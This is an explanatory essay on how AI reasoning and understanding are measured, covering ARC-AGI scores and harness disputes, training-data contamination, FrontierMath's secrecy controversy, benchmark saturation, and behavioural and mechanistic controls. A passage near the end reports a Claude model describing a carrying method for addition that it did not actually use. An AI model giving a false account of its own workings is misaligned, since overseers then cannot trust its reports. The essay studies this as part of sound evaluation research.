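Measurement is still possible without a perfect criterion. Psychologists have the same problem with intelligence, so they combine several kinds of indirect evidence. Testers can do this for each faculty separately. For example, a model with good theory of mind should notice when the recipient of an email doesn't know something the sender takes for granted, and testers can look for this in real correspondence. If the model does well, that is evidence that it has the faculty, but not that such faculties amount to sapience.

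The lack of a check on sapience scores would matter more if developers began to compete for them. If a coding score rises but coding doesn't improve, users eventually notice that the programs don't work. A misleading sapience score might never cause such an obvious failure. Commercial pressure could also push scores up or down, since a company selling an AI companion might want it to seem highly self-aware, while another might prefer a low score to avoid questions about whether its product has moral status.

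## ARC-AGI: a test of new problems and how its scores rose

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle tests designed to make training exposure help as little as possible. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the first version in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Each puzzle has its own rule, which the solver must work out from a few examples, so practice on one puzzle shouldn't give away the answer to the next. Models' scores have nevertheless risen from near zero to near 100%. The models may have become good at new problems in general, or only at the kind of new problem that ARC-AGI contains.

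### Intelligence as efficiency in learning

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. He objects to judging machines by their skill at a task, because developers can reach any level of skill by adding training data or built-in knowledge. A person who plays chess well must be good at learning, since nobody is born knowing the game, but a chess program may play better than any person and still be unable to learn anything else.

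His definition takes account of what a system knew at the start (its priors), how much experience it had, and how far the task differs from anything in that experience. In simplified form, the credit for reaching a given level of skill at a task is

credit = generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience).

If two equally knowledgeable beginners reach the same standard at chess, one after 200 games and the other after 20 million, the first is far more intelligent by this measure. The full definition averages over many tasks and measures its terms by the length of computer programs, which nobody can calculate exactly for a real system. ARC-AGI is a practical substitute, designed to keep the bottom of the fraction small by giving only a few examples and requiring only "core knowledge" that young children have, such as counting, symmetry and the fact that objects persist.

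Intelligence as Chollet defines it is narrower than sapience, since a system could learn quickly without reflecting on anything. But the working definition of understanding includes applying what one has grasped to new cases, and ARC-AGI tests this more directly than most benchmarks do.

### The puzzles and who can see them

In the first two versions, a puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same rule changes the first grid into the second in every pair, and the solver has to apply it to a new grid. A simple rule from ARC-AGI-1 is that objects fall. A harder puzzle, from ARC-AGI-2, shows coloured objects and a rectangular frame with holes. The solver has to cut the picture down to the frame, resize the objects and put each one in the hole that matches its shape. An answer counts only if every cell is right.

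Each version has a public set, which shows the format, and two hidden sets, one semi-private and one fully private. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded and which now runs the tests, uses the semi-private set to score commercial models. These models run on their developers' computers, so the foundation has to send the puzzles there, and a company could in principle keep them. The fully private set is for contests in which people submit programs without seeing the puzzles. Even then, the scores can reveal a little about the puzzles. By 2024, contest organisers had released about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private puzzles, and Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, acknowledge a substantial risk that entrants had tuned their programs to those puzzles.

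### From 20% to 92.5%

| Date | Version | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | Contest winner | 20% |
| Late 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | Best contest entry | 55.5% |
| Late 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | Preview of OpenAI's o3 | 88% |
| May 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | OpenAI's o3 | 3.0% |
| November 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Contest winner | 24% |
| Late 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 3 Pro with an added harness | 54% |
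| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | Leading model | 92.5% |

The 2020 contestants solved 49% of the private puzzles between them, mostly with programs that tried huge numbers of possible rules until one fitted the examples. This method involves little reasoning, and ARC-AGI-2 leaves out puzzles that are easy to solve this way.

Language models, by contrast, made little progress for years. Developers scaled up training more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024, but the best score was still only about 34%. The 2024 contest ended with its $600,000 grand prize unclaimed, which *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) called strong evidence that the solution didn't exist yet. The o3 preview scored 88% at around the same time. It wasn't eligible for the contest, and the run cost an estimated $20,000 per puzzle, but its score shows how quickly a claim about what AI can't do may go out of date.

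Scores fell on ARC-AGI-2. o3 scored 3.0%, and the foundation treats anything below 5% as noise. Part of the later rise came from harnesses, programs that make a model propose a rule, check it against the examples and revise it. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that a harness from the company Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54% and its cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. Without an added harness, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026).

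The human standard of 100% on ARC-AGI-2 means only that at least two testers solved each puzzle. Individual attempts at a test grid succeeded 66% of the time.

### Why a small model did well

A score can be accurate even when the usual explanation for it is wrong. In June 2025 Sapient Intelligence, a company in Singapore, published its Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which links a slow module for planning to a fast one for details. Sapient described the design as inspired by the brain and reported a score of 41% on ARC-AGI-1. The model has only 27 million parameters, and Sapient trained it on about 1,000 puzzles.

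ARC Prize checked this claim in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. The model scored 32% on the semi-private puzzles, which is impressive for its size, and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize then ran an ablation, removing or replacing one part of the system at a time to see how much each contributed. An ordinary model of the same size came within about five points of the original, so the two modules contributed little. A loop that feeds the model's answer back to it for correction mattered far more. A single round of correction raised the score by 13 points.

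Sapient had trained the model on the example pairs from the 400 puzzles used to test it, though not on the test grids or their solutions. When ARC Prize trained the model on those pairs alone, it still scored 31%. Most of its success therefore came from learning the rules of the particular puzzles in the test, not from a skill it had acquired on other puzzles.

When it answers, the model also receives only the test grid and an identification code, not the examples, so it must have learned during training which rule belongs to which code. The Tiny Recursive Model, a later and even smaller system, works similarly. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that the model got every puzzle wrong when researchers replaced the code with a blank or random one.

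ARC Prize doesn't regard this as a leak, because the model never had the answers. It fits Chollet's definition in one respect, since the model learns each rule from very few examples. But the model has to be trained again for every new puzzle and can do nothing else, so its 32% score is not a sign of brain-like reasoning or broad ability.

### The colour code

Another doubt is whether large commercial models have trained on ARC material. Testers send them each grid as rows of digits, one digit per colour, and the prompt doesn't mention colours or ARC-AGI. Yet when the foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's written reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the correct colours for those digits. Chollet and colleagues conclude that the model's training data contained a lot of ARC material. They can't tell whether Google included it deliberately, or how much it raised the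 score.

The colour code is public, so this isn't evidence that the hidden puzzles leaked. The worry is that models may have been trained on the test task on a very large scale. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes how a developer could have a model invent new puzzles in the ARC format, solve them and check the solutions, then train it on the successful reasoning. After millions of rounds, most hidden puzzles would closely resemble one the model had practised on. The foundation believes something like this has happened with the first two versions, intentionally or not.

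A preliminary experiment supports the suspicion. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) replaced the digits with symbols such as "!" and "&". The puzzles stayed the same, but GPT-5.2 did substantially worse on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Symbols had hardly affected GPT-4 on Lewis and Mitchell's digit grids, so they aren't always harder to handle. But Beger and colleagues used the public puzzles, and the model may have remembered some of them in their usual form. The drop therefore shows that the model depends on the familiar format, but not how much this contributes to its scores on hidden puzzles.

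### Right answers from unintended rules

The main study by Beger and colleagues examined how models reach correct answers. It used ConceptARC, a set of simpler puzzles in the ARC format, each built around a concept such as "inside and outside". OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 had to give both the answer and the rule. The researchers then judged whether each rule was the intended one, an unintended one that also fitted the examples, or wrong.

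In one puzzle, the input is a row of colours, each represented by an arbitrary digit, and the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to take the second smallest of the least frequent digits. This fits every example and gives the right answer, but only because of how the digits were assigned. With a different colour code, the picture would look the same but the rule could fail.

When o3 received the grids as text and could use programming tools, it got 75.6% of the puzzles right, slightly more than the human average of 73%. But about 27% of its correct answers came with unintended or wrong rules, compared with about 7% for people. The true human figure could be higher, because the researchers couldn't classify about 19% of the rules that went with people's correct answers. People also saw coloured pictures rather than digits, and might have found numerical shortcuts too if given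 the text version.

In over 90% of the cases the researchers examined, the model's answer matched the rule it stated. The stated rules are therefore reasonable evidence of how the models solved the puzzles, though a model may not have used the rule it stated.

When the models worked from pictures, their scores understated their grasp of the concepts, rather than overstating it as in the other format. o3 got 29.2% of the grids right but stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles. For Gemini, the figures were 5.8% and 23.5%. The models often identified the rule but failed to draw the answer, partly because they misjudged the size of the grid.

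These models date from 2025. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, generated 1,600 new puzzles of the same kind and tested newer open-weight models on ten grids per puzzle. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the grids right, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. Mondorf and colleagues take this to mean that models have trouble applying a rule consistently. But as with Mancoridis and colleagues' ten-question standard, a model that had learned every rule could still fail most of the puzzles by making occasional errors.

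They also examined the models' internal activity. Puzzles that called for the same operation, such as moving or recolouring an object, produced similar activity even when their rules and layouts were very different. This is evidence of abstraction, since memorising puzzles would not require grouping them this way. But the groups matched operations more closely than the broader concepts ConceptARC was designed around.

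### ARC-AGI-3 and its scoring

The third version, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games. The player has to work out the rules, and even the goal, by pressing keys and clicking, then win a series of increasingly difficult levels. There are 25 public games and 55 in each of the two hidden sets. The designers made the hidden games differ from the public ones so that training on imitations of the public games would help less.

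The score depends on how few actions the player needs. If a typical good human player finishes a level in h actions and the model takes a, the model's score for the level is

min(1.15, h/a)².

A model that takes twice as many actions as the human player therefore gets 25%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level is worth 1/15 of the total and the last is worth 5/15. A model that won only the first level of every game, as efficiently as the human player, would score about 7%.

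At release, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score of any model on the semi-private games, 0.50%, according to the April revision of *ARC-AGI-3*. The test stops a model that takes five times as many actions as people do, so any level it wins earns at least about 4% of that level's credit. Winning slowly would have produced a higher score, so 0.50% means that Claude rarely got past the opening levels.

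People again solve "100%" of the games, meaning at least two of the ten testers finished each one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) uses the foundation's game records to estimate that the average tester scored 48%.

### One model, two harnesses

The foundation at first allowed no special harness on its official leaderboard, because it feared that people would put their own knowledge of the games into this software around the model. Its evidence came from a harness that researchers at Duke University had built while working with three of the public games. On a variant of a fourth game, the harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1%, but on a fifth game Claude scored 0.0% with and without it. The foundation concluded that gains from such harnesses don't carry over to new games, though its example suggests that they carry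 over to some and not others.

In July 2026 OpenAI objected that the official setup was itself a bad harness. It discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game afresh on each turn from a record of its moves and some brief notes. When the record grew too long, the setup deleted the oldest part. OpenAI switched on two settings from its own products. One keeps the private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

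When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, the foundation tested it with two harnesses. The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, keeps only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness keeps OpenAI's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the results on the semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort.

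| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% on the same games under two sets of conditions, so the difference doesn't show progress over time. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored on the semi-private games. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that its own coverage did too, and points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is between Sol's 7.8% and Astra's 62.7%, which still shows a very large gain for models released within months of each other.

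In the table, Astra did better under the Standard harness with no private reasoning than with a little, which supports OpenAI's complaint. This may be because a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in its visible notes, which the Standard harness preserves.

The Standard harness is better for comparing companies, and the foundation thinks a future AGI should be able to cope with it. But the Provider Adapter is closer to the conditions under which people played, because the human testers didn't forget their reasoning after every move. For someone who wants to know whether Astra can learn an unfamiliar game, 99.9% is the more relevant figure.

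### The dispute over Astra

OpenAI states in its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model has reached the ceiling of ARC-AGI-3. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes the company's president, Greg Brockman, as suggesting that people may look back on about this time, and perhaps this model, as the point when AGI was created.

ARC Prize doesn't agree, although it calls the result a major milestone. It writes of Astra that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", and adds that it warned at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a top score wouldn't prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of life. Chollet said in 2024 that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. No single benchmark could establish that, and it may be hard to tell whether such tasks have become impossible to invent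 or nobody has thought of one yet.

According to Live Science, independent researchers and benchmark designers warn that Astra's record scores depend on heavy prompt optimisation. That criticism doesn't fit the ARC-AGI-3 result very well, because the Provider Adapter, as the foundation describes it, manages the model's memory and supplies no hints about the games. The criticism applies better to the Duke harness.

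There is a good case that Astra's score reflects a general skill. It couldn't have found the rules of the semi-private games in public text, and the designers had checked that random play would almost never win a level. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, so it could have relied little on trial and error. Its notes recorded where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next. In a separate trial with programming tools, it wrote a program to navigate a maze game, extended it to handle guards and patrols, and wrote another to check its predictions against what happened. This comes close to meeting the working definition of understanding, at least within a small and tidy world.

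A leak of the semi-private games is possible but doesn't explain the results well. OpenAI's earlier models had played those games on the company's computers, so the company could have recorded them. But a model that had memorised the solutions should have done well with either harness, and Astra lost more than a third of its score when it had to rely on its own notes.

Practice on similar games is a more serious possibility. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that a developer could train a model on large numbers of imitation games, and ARC Prize doesn't say how much of this practice Astra had. Such practice might have taught it a general way of exploring unfamiliar systems, which would be a real skill, or habits that work only in games of this type. Scores on more games in the same format can't distinguish the two.

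Chollet's fraction explains why the foundation and OpenAI can agree on the score and still disagree about what it means. ARC-AGI-3 counts only the actions a player takes in a new game, which are the last and smallest part of the player's experience. Human testers also have years of earlier experience, often including video games, but they have read far less text than a language model trains on. Astra learned the games more efficiently than people did by the test's measure, but whether it did so by Chollet's full definition also depends on what was in its training data, which outsiders don't know.

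## Secret, fresh and generated tests, and controls for other routes to the answer

Outsiders rarely know what a model has trained on, so test designers try to make the training data matter less. They can keep the questions secret, replace them often or have a program write them. They can also design the test to distinguish between the different ways a model might reach an answer, as psychologists do with animals and infants.

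### Secret questions

A model can't recall the answer to a question it has never trained on, so a secret test blocks the most direct kind of contamination. The model may still have trained on similar questions. Repeated testing also makes a test less secret, which is a known risk for ARC-AGI's private puzzles.

The value of a secret test depends largely on who has access to it. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI, a research organisation, announced in November 2024. Epoch AI had told the mathematicians who wrote the problems not to email each other about them or use online editors. On 20 December OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored just over 25%, according to Fortune (2025). The same day, Epoch AI released a new version of its paper thanking OpenAI for its support, which earlier versions had not mentioned.

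In January 2025 a contractor complained in a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that many contributors hadn't known about the funding. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised and confirmed that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions. He added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and would receive the questions but not the solutions for a held-out set of 50.

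Epoch AI was still preparing that held-out set, so nobody could use it to check o3's score. Epoch's lead mathematician thought the score was genuine but wouldn't vouch for it. An OpenAI researcher said publicly that the company had not trained on the problems or used them to guide o3's development.

Even a firm promise not to train on the problems wouldn't have satisfied some critics. Commenters on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* pointed out that a company with its own copy can test experimental models as often as it likes and keep the changes that raise the score. Its competitors would have to ask Epoch AI for each result. Such selection can inflate a score even if no problems leak into the training data, although it can also help a company build a better model.

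A held-out set of 50 problems is also rather small. If a model's true accuracy were 25% on both the held-out problems and the other 250, chance alone would produce a gap of more than 13 percentage points about one time in 20. The held-out set could therefore expose wholesale memorisation, but probably not a modest advantage on the other 250.

In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the released version of o3, which scored about 10%. This didn't settle the dispute, because OpenAI had changed the model since December and, in its own test, had used a different selection of problems and probably more computing power.

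Secrecy also means that few people can check the questions. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected or removed 42% of the FrontierMath problems because of errors, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Only 12 of the remaining 338 problems are public. Outsiders found the GPQA leak by reading Soofi S's training data, but they couldn't have found most of these errors by reading the problems.

OpenAI still has exclusive access to some of the problems. In September 2026, its GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, the hardest group, according to the technology news site QbitAI. Recall of the problems OpenAI holds can't explain the whole score, because at 97.6% the model must also have solved nearly all the others. Training on similar mathematics could well have contributed, but the skill would still be real.

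### Whether secret tests last longer

A benchmark is saturated when top scores are so high and so close together that it no longer separates the best models. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, compared 60 text benchmarks to find out which kinds this happens to. They collected most of them from AI developers' reports. For a benchmark with n questions, where s₁ is the best score and s₅ the fifth best, their saturation index is

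S = exp(−R²), with R = (s₁ − s₅) / √([s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n).

R measures the gap between the models relative to the gap that chance might produce. If the models are almost tied, R is near 0 and the index is near 1. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the top five scores ran from 98.2% to 99.2%. That gives an R of 0.30 and an index of 0.92, which Akhtar and colleagues class as very high saturation.

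The usual formula for chance variation divides by n, but this one divides by √n. The researchers chose √n to stop a few very large benchmarks from dominating the results. With n, the index for MATH-500 would be only 0.14. When they tried n on all 60 benchmarks, the order stayed much the same, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, out of five. Their finding that 29 of the 60 were highly saturated is therefore less secure than their comparisons between benchmarks.

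They found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, and they advise designers not to rely on secrecy alone. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even if secrecy halved the risk of saturation, from 48% to 24%, there would still be about a one-in-four chance that two or more of those four were saturated. They also compared how saturated the benchmarks were at one point in time, not how quickly each became saturated.

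If private benchmarks saturate as readily as public ones, there are two possible explanations. Developers may learn what kind of question to expect and train for it, even when the questions themselves are secret. Akhtar and colleagues favour something like this, arguing that repeated work towards a fixed target brings the best models' scores together. Alternatively, models may really improve until they can solve nearly everything in the test, whether it is public or not. Akhtar and colleagues accept that saturation can reflect mastery of a task.

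The finding counts against the explanation that models saturate benchmarks mainly by recalling leaked answers, because public tests should then saturate much more readily than hidden ones. It can't separate real improvement from practice on similar questions, which affects both kinds of test. It also doesn't show that secrecy is useless. Designers hide questions to keep each score from being inflated, and five scores can be equally close together whether or not they are inflated. A better check is to write new questions that match the old ones and compare the scores, as Zhang and colleagues did for school arithmetic.

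Age and size were the strongest predictors of saturation in the researchers' combined analysis. Age alone had a small effect: 43% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, a difference that could be due to chance. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, but this is partly because the formula for saturation includes benchmark size. Among benchmarks of similar age, those written by experts tended to be less saturated.

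### Fresh questions

Designers can also publish their questions and replace them before most models have trained on them. LiveBench, which Colin White and colleagues launched in 2024, regularly adds questions from sources such as recent mathematics competitions, research papers and news articles. A model whose training ended in March can't have trained on questions from a competition held the following June. Designers can publish fresh questions after using them, so outsiders can check them for errors.

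This works only if testers know when each model's training ended, and it doesn't stop a model with web access from looking up the answers. It also makes scores from different months hard to compare, since the new questions may be harder or easier than the ones they replaced. Someone has to keep finding and checking new material for as long as the benchmark is in use.

Fresh questions don't stop developers from preparing for a familiar format. LiveBench's index was 0.99, with the top five models only about one point apart. But they scored only about 79%, so Akhtar and colleagues describe this as stagnation rather than mastery. The models may share weaknesses, or some of the questions may be faulty. LiveCodeBench, a programming test that also adds new problems, had an index of 0.77. The researchers still recommend regular updates, but these two cases suggest that updates are better at preventing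 recall than at keeping a benchmark useful for ranking the best models.

For tests borrowed from psychology, new text isn't enough, because a retold Sally-Anne story is fresh only in its wording.

### Questions written by a program

A program can write an almost unlimited number of new questions. With 40 names for its two characters, 50 objects and 20 containers, a single false-belief template produces about 30 million stories (40 × 39 × 50 × 20 × 19). Testers don't need to keep the stories secret, because a developer who trained a model on a million of them would still leave nearly all of them unused. The program also produces the right answer to each question, and testers can give a model hundreds of versions to see how consistent its answers are.

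But a model that always names the first hiding place would get all 30 million right unless the program also varies the events, as Ullman did. Even then, a developer with the program can use it to create practice material, and the model may learn to handle every kind of event the program can produce but no others.

Fourteen of the 60 benchmarks in Akhtar and colleagues' study used templates, and they showed no clear difference in saturation from the others. Generated tests also tend to favour abilities that a program can mark. For example, stories about where someone will look for her keys are easy to generate, but stories about whether a remark was tactless are much harder.

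### Lessons from a horse and some puppets

Psychologists who study animals and infants can't rely on what their subjects say, so they infer abilities from behaviour that may have a simpler cause. The standard cautionary example is Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans usually failed when he couldn't see anyone who knew the answer. The horse had been watching for small, unintended movements that people made when he reached the right number.

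Pfungst exposed Hans by thinking of another way the horse might be succeeding and removing it. Hiding the sums from the public wouldn't have worked, because Hans could answer new ones as long as the questioner knew the answer. Testers can use Pfungst's method with AI by listing the other possible explanations before collecting data, designing a control task for which those explanations predict different results, and examining the mistakes as well as the score.

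Research on infants shows why the list has to be long. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed babies a wooden character trying to climb a hill. One figure pushed it up and another pushed it down. Most of the babies then reached for the helper, and the researchers took this as evidence that babies judge others by their behavior. In 2012 Damian Scarf and colleagues noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill, and suspected that babies liked the bouncing. When they made it bounce at the bottom instead, babies tended to choose the figure that had pushed it down. A later replication across many laboratories found no preference for the helper.

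Controls like these don't depend on secrecy. They mostly require time and imagination to think of rival explanations, and nobody can be sure of having thought of them all.

### Testing whether a model uses its confidence

Ackerman's experiments on self-knowledge are a good example of this approach. His Delegate Game rewards accurate self-knowledge by letting a model pass questions to a teammate. If the model and its teammate each know half the answers, delegating at random gives the team 50% accuracy, but a model that knows exactly which questions it will get right can raise this to 75% (0.50 + 0.50 × 0.50).

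He used 447 hard science questions from GPQA and 500 factual questions from another benchmark, each in a multiple-choice and a short-answer version. Before playing, each model saw a record of its teammate's earlier answers. Nearly all the models delegated more to a better teammate, so they understood the point of the game.

The main rival explanation was that a model might delegate questions that look hard to anyone, so Ackerman corrected for topic, length and similar signs. These signs often influenced the decision as much as the model's own confidence did, and they could mislead it. For example, several models were more likely to delegate questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those. Nearly 30% of the signs that significantly predicted delegation were misleading in this way.

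Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its teammate ever outscored what the stronger of the two would have achieved alone, by 5.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another. In most cases the team did substantially worse than its stronger member. This doesn't necessarily mean the models lacked self-knowledge. OpenAI's models tended not to delegate, even to a teammate with a perfect record, which may be a result of post-training. When models chose to answer rather than delegate, they also changed nearly 30% of their answers, so their confidence may have changed too.

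In the Second Chance Game, a model has to change an answer it can't see. Ackerman listed other reasons a model might change its answer more often when told it was wrong, and worked out what each would predict.

| What the model might be doing | What should then happen | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing at random | It does no better than chance on questions it first got wrong | All the models that changed more often beat chance |
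| Choosing an implausible option | It doesn't favour its original second choice | Most models favoured their second choice, but several didn't |
| Making its choice more random | Its probabilities become more evenly spread | This happened in several models |
| Predicting its first answer and avoiding it | It favours its original second choice | Most models did |

He could check all of this only on multiple-choice questions and for models whose probabilities were available. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had results on both question sets that fitted self-prediction and none of the alternatives. At best, models changed their answers about half as often as perfect self-prediction would allow.

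The table omits the possibility that a model told its answer was wrong might treat the question as a trick and reject the obvious answer, without taking into account what it had said itself. Telling it that another system had answered wrongly would help to separate this from reasoning about its own answer. Ackerman also notes that developers may have trained some models to identify the subjects they are bad at, and that he had no human scores for comparison.

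There seems to be no available repeat of these experiments with newer models. Oliveira (2026), in *The Metacognitive Probe*, tested eight models in April 2026, including the newer Claude Opus 4.6, but relied mostly on their stated confidence. On 12 factual questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash claimed 100% confidence 11 times and 95% once, although the scoring program marked only eight answers correct. A system that asked a person for help only when the model's stated confidence was below 80% would not have asked for help on any of these questions.

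Unlike *AwarenessBench*, Oliveira's scoring deducts up to 30 points for confidence that hardly varies, which reduced Flash's score to 41 out of 100. However, he set the thresholds for these deductions after seeing the data, and none of his five tasks met both of his standards of reliability. His check of individual mistakes was useful because it showed that the program had rejected one of Flash's answers for an extra middle initial, even though the answer named the right three Nobel Prize winners.

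### Predicting success one question at a time

A model's total score is a poor guide to which new questions it will get right. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, a 2025 preprint that *Nature* published in 2026, Lexin Zhou, Lorenzo Pacchiardi and colleagues try to predict this from each question's demands. They wrote 18 scales for demands such as logical reasoning, specialised knowledge and working out what other people think. GPT-4o then rated questions from 63 tasks on every scale, with 0 for no demand and 5 or more for a very high one.

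The question about mouldy Pringles, for instance, would get one rating for reasoning about Mary's mind and another for everyday knowledge of opaque cans. For each scale, the researchers plot how often a model succeeds at each level of demand, and define its ability as the level at which it succeeds half the time. They also train a program to predict from all of a question's ratings whether the model will answer it correctly. Across 15 models, these predictions were better than those of programs that worked directly from the questions' text, especially for new tasks and benchmarks.

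The ratings can show when a test measures the wrong thing. For example, a set of civil service exam questions meant to test logical reasoning also required a lot of knowledge and metacognition. One scale rates how unusual a question is, and so how unlikely it is that a model's training data included something similar. If a model solves very demanding questions in one benchmark but fails equally demanding ones elsewhere, testers have reason to check whether the first benchmark's questions leaked into its training data.

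However, the scales describe what people would find demanding, and other things may be hard for models. Moving the blank cell in Lewis and Mitchell's digit puzzles hurt GPT-4's performance but not people's, yet a rater would probably have given both versions the same ratings. As with Centaur, accurate prediction also doesn't establish how a model reaches its answers, because demand ratings could predict the results of a model that solves problems by some unexpected method.

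### Looking inside the model

The methods so far rely on a model's behavior. Researchers with access to a model's parameters can also study how it produces an answer, which gives more direct evidence of whether it reasons or looks things up. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), the philosophers Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz use such research to propose three levels of understanding, each with its own sign inside the model.

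At the first level, which they call conceptual understanding, a model has one internal pattern that responds to the same thing in different forms. Anthropic found a pattern in one of its Claude models that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. For a psychology test, researchers could look for a pattern that marks a belief as false however the story is worded.

The next level is understanding the state of the world, which requires a model to connect facts and track changes. Researchers trained a small model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, and could then read the position of the pieces from its internal activity. When they changed that activity to represent a different position, the model predicted moves that were legal in the new position. Changing the activity was an important test because researchers can find information in a model that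 the model never uses.

The highest level is principled understanding, in which a model replaces many memorised facts with one procedure that produces them all. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small model to add numbers on a clock-like scale, where counting starts again at 0 after 112. At first it memorised the sums in its training data and failed on others. After much more training it could also do new sums, and the researchers found that it was treating numbers as rotations around a circle. A table of answers could have produced the same test score, but the researchers ruled that out by examining the model's internal workings.

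Beckmann and Queloz don't claim that such models understand as people do. They point out that models often use several mechanisms at once, some principled and some crude. When Anthropic studied how a Claude model added 36 and 59, it found one pathway that estimated the answer and another that worked out the last digit. When asked how it did this, the model described the school method of carrying the one. So a model may contain a good procedure and still use a shortcut for a particular question, and its account of its method may be false.

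The clearest results come from small models that do one simple task, and nobody has traced how a large model produces its answers across a whole battery of psychology tests. Outsiders can't trace this in most commercial models because companies keep the parameters private. For functionalists, internal states of the right kind would be strong evidence of understanding, but finding them wouldn't answer Searle's objection.

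### Matching remedies to problems

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret questions | Recall of published answers | Practice on similar questions; access by whoever holds the test | Outsiders can't check for errors |
| Fresh questions | Recall of answers published before the model's training ended | Practice on the format; answers found online during the test | Constant work; scores hard to compare over time |
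| Questions written by a program | Recall of particular questions; too few questions | Rules that work for the whole template | Covers only what a program can write and mark |
| Altered versions of known tests | Reliance on the familiar answer | Training on published alterations; extra demands added by the change | Needs scores from people on both versions |
| Rival explanations and control tasks | Success by a simpler method | Methods nobody thought of | Time and expertise |
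| Games that require a model to use its confidence | Learned talk about its own mind | Cues that the controls miss | Many trials; probabilities that some companies withhold |
| Ratings of what each question demands | Totals that don't predict success elsewhere | How the model reaches its answers | Scales and ratings that need checking |
| Study of a model's internal workings | Uncertainty about how it reaches its answers | Whether the right mechanism amounts to understanding | Access to parameters; slow, specialised work |
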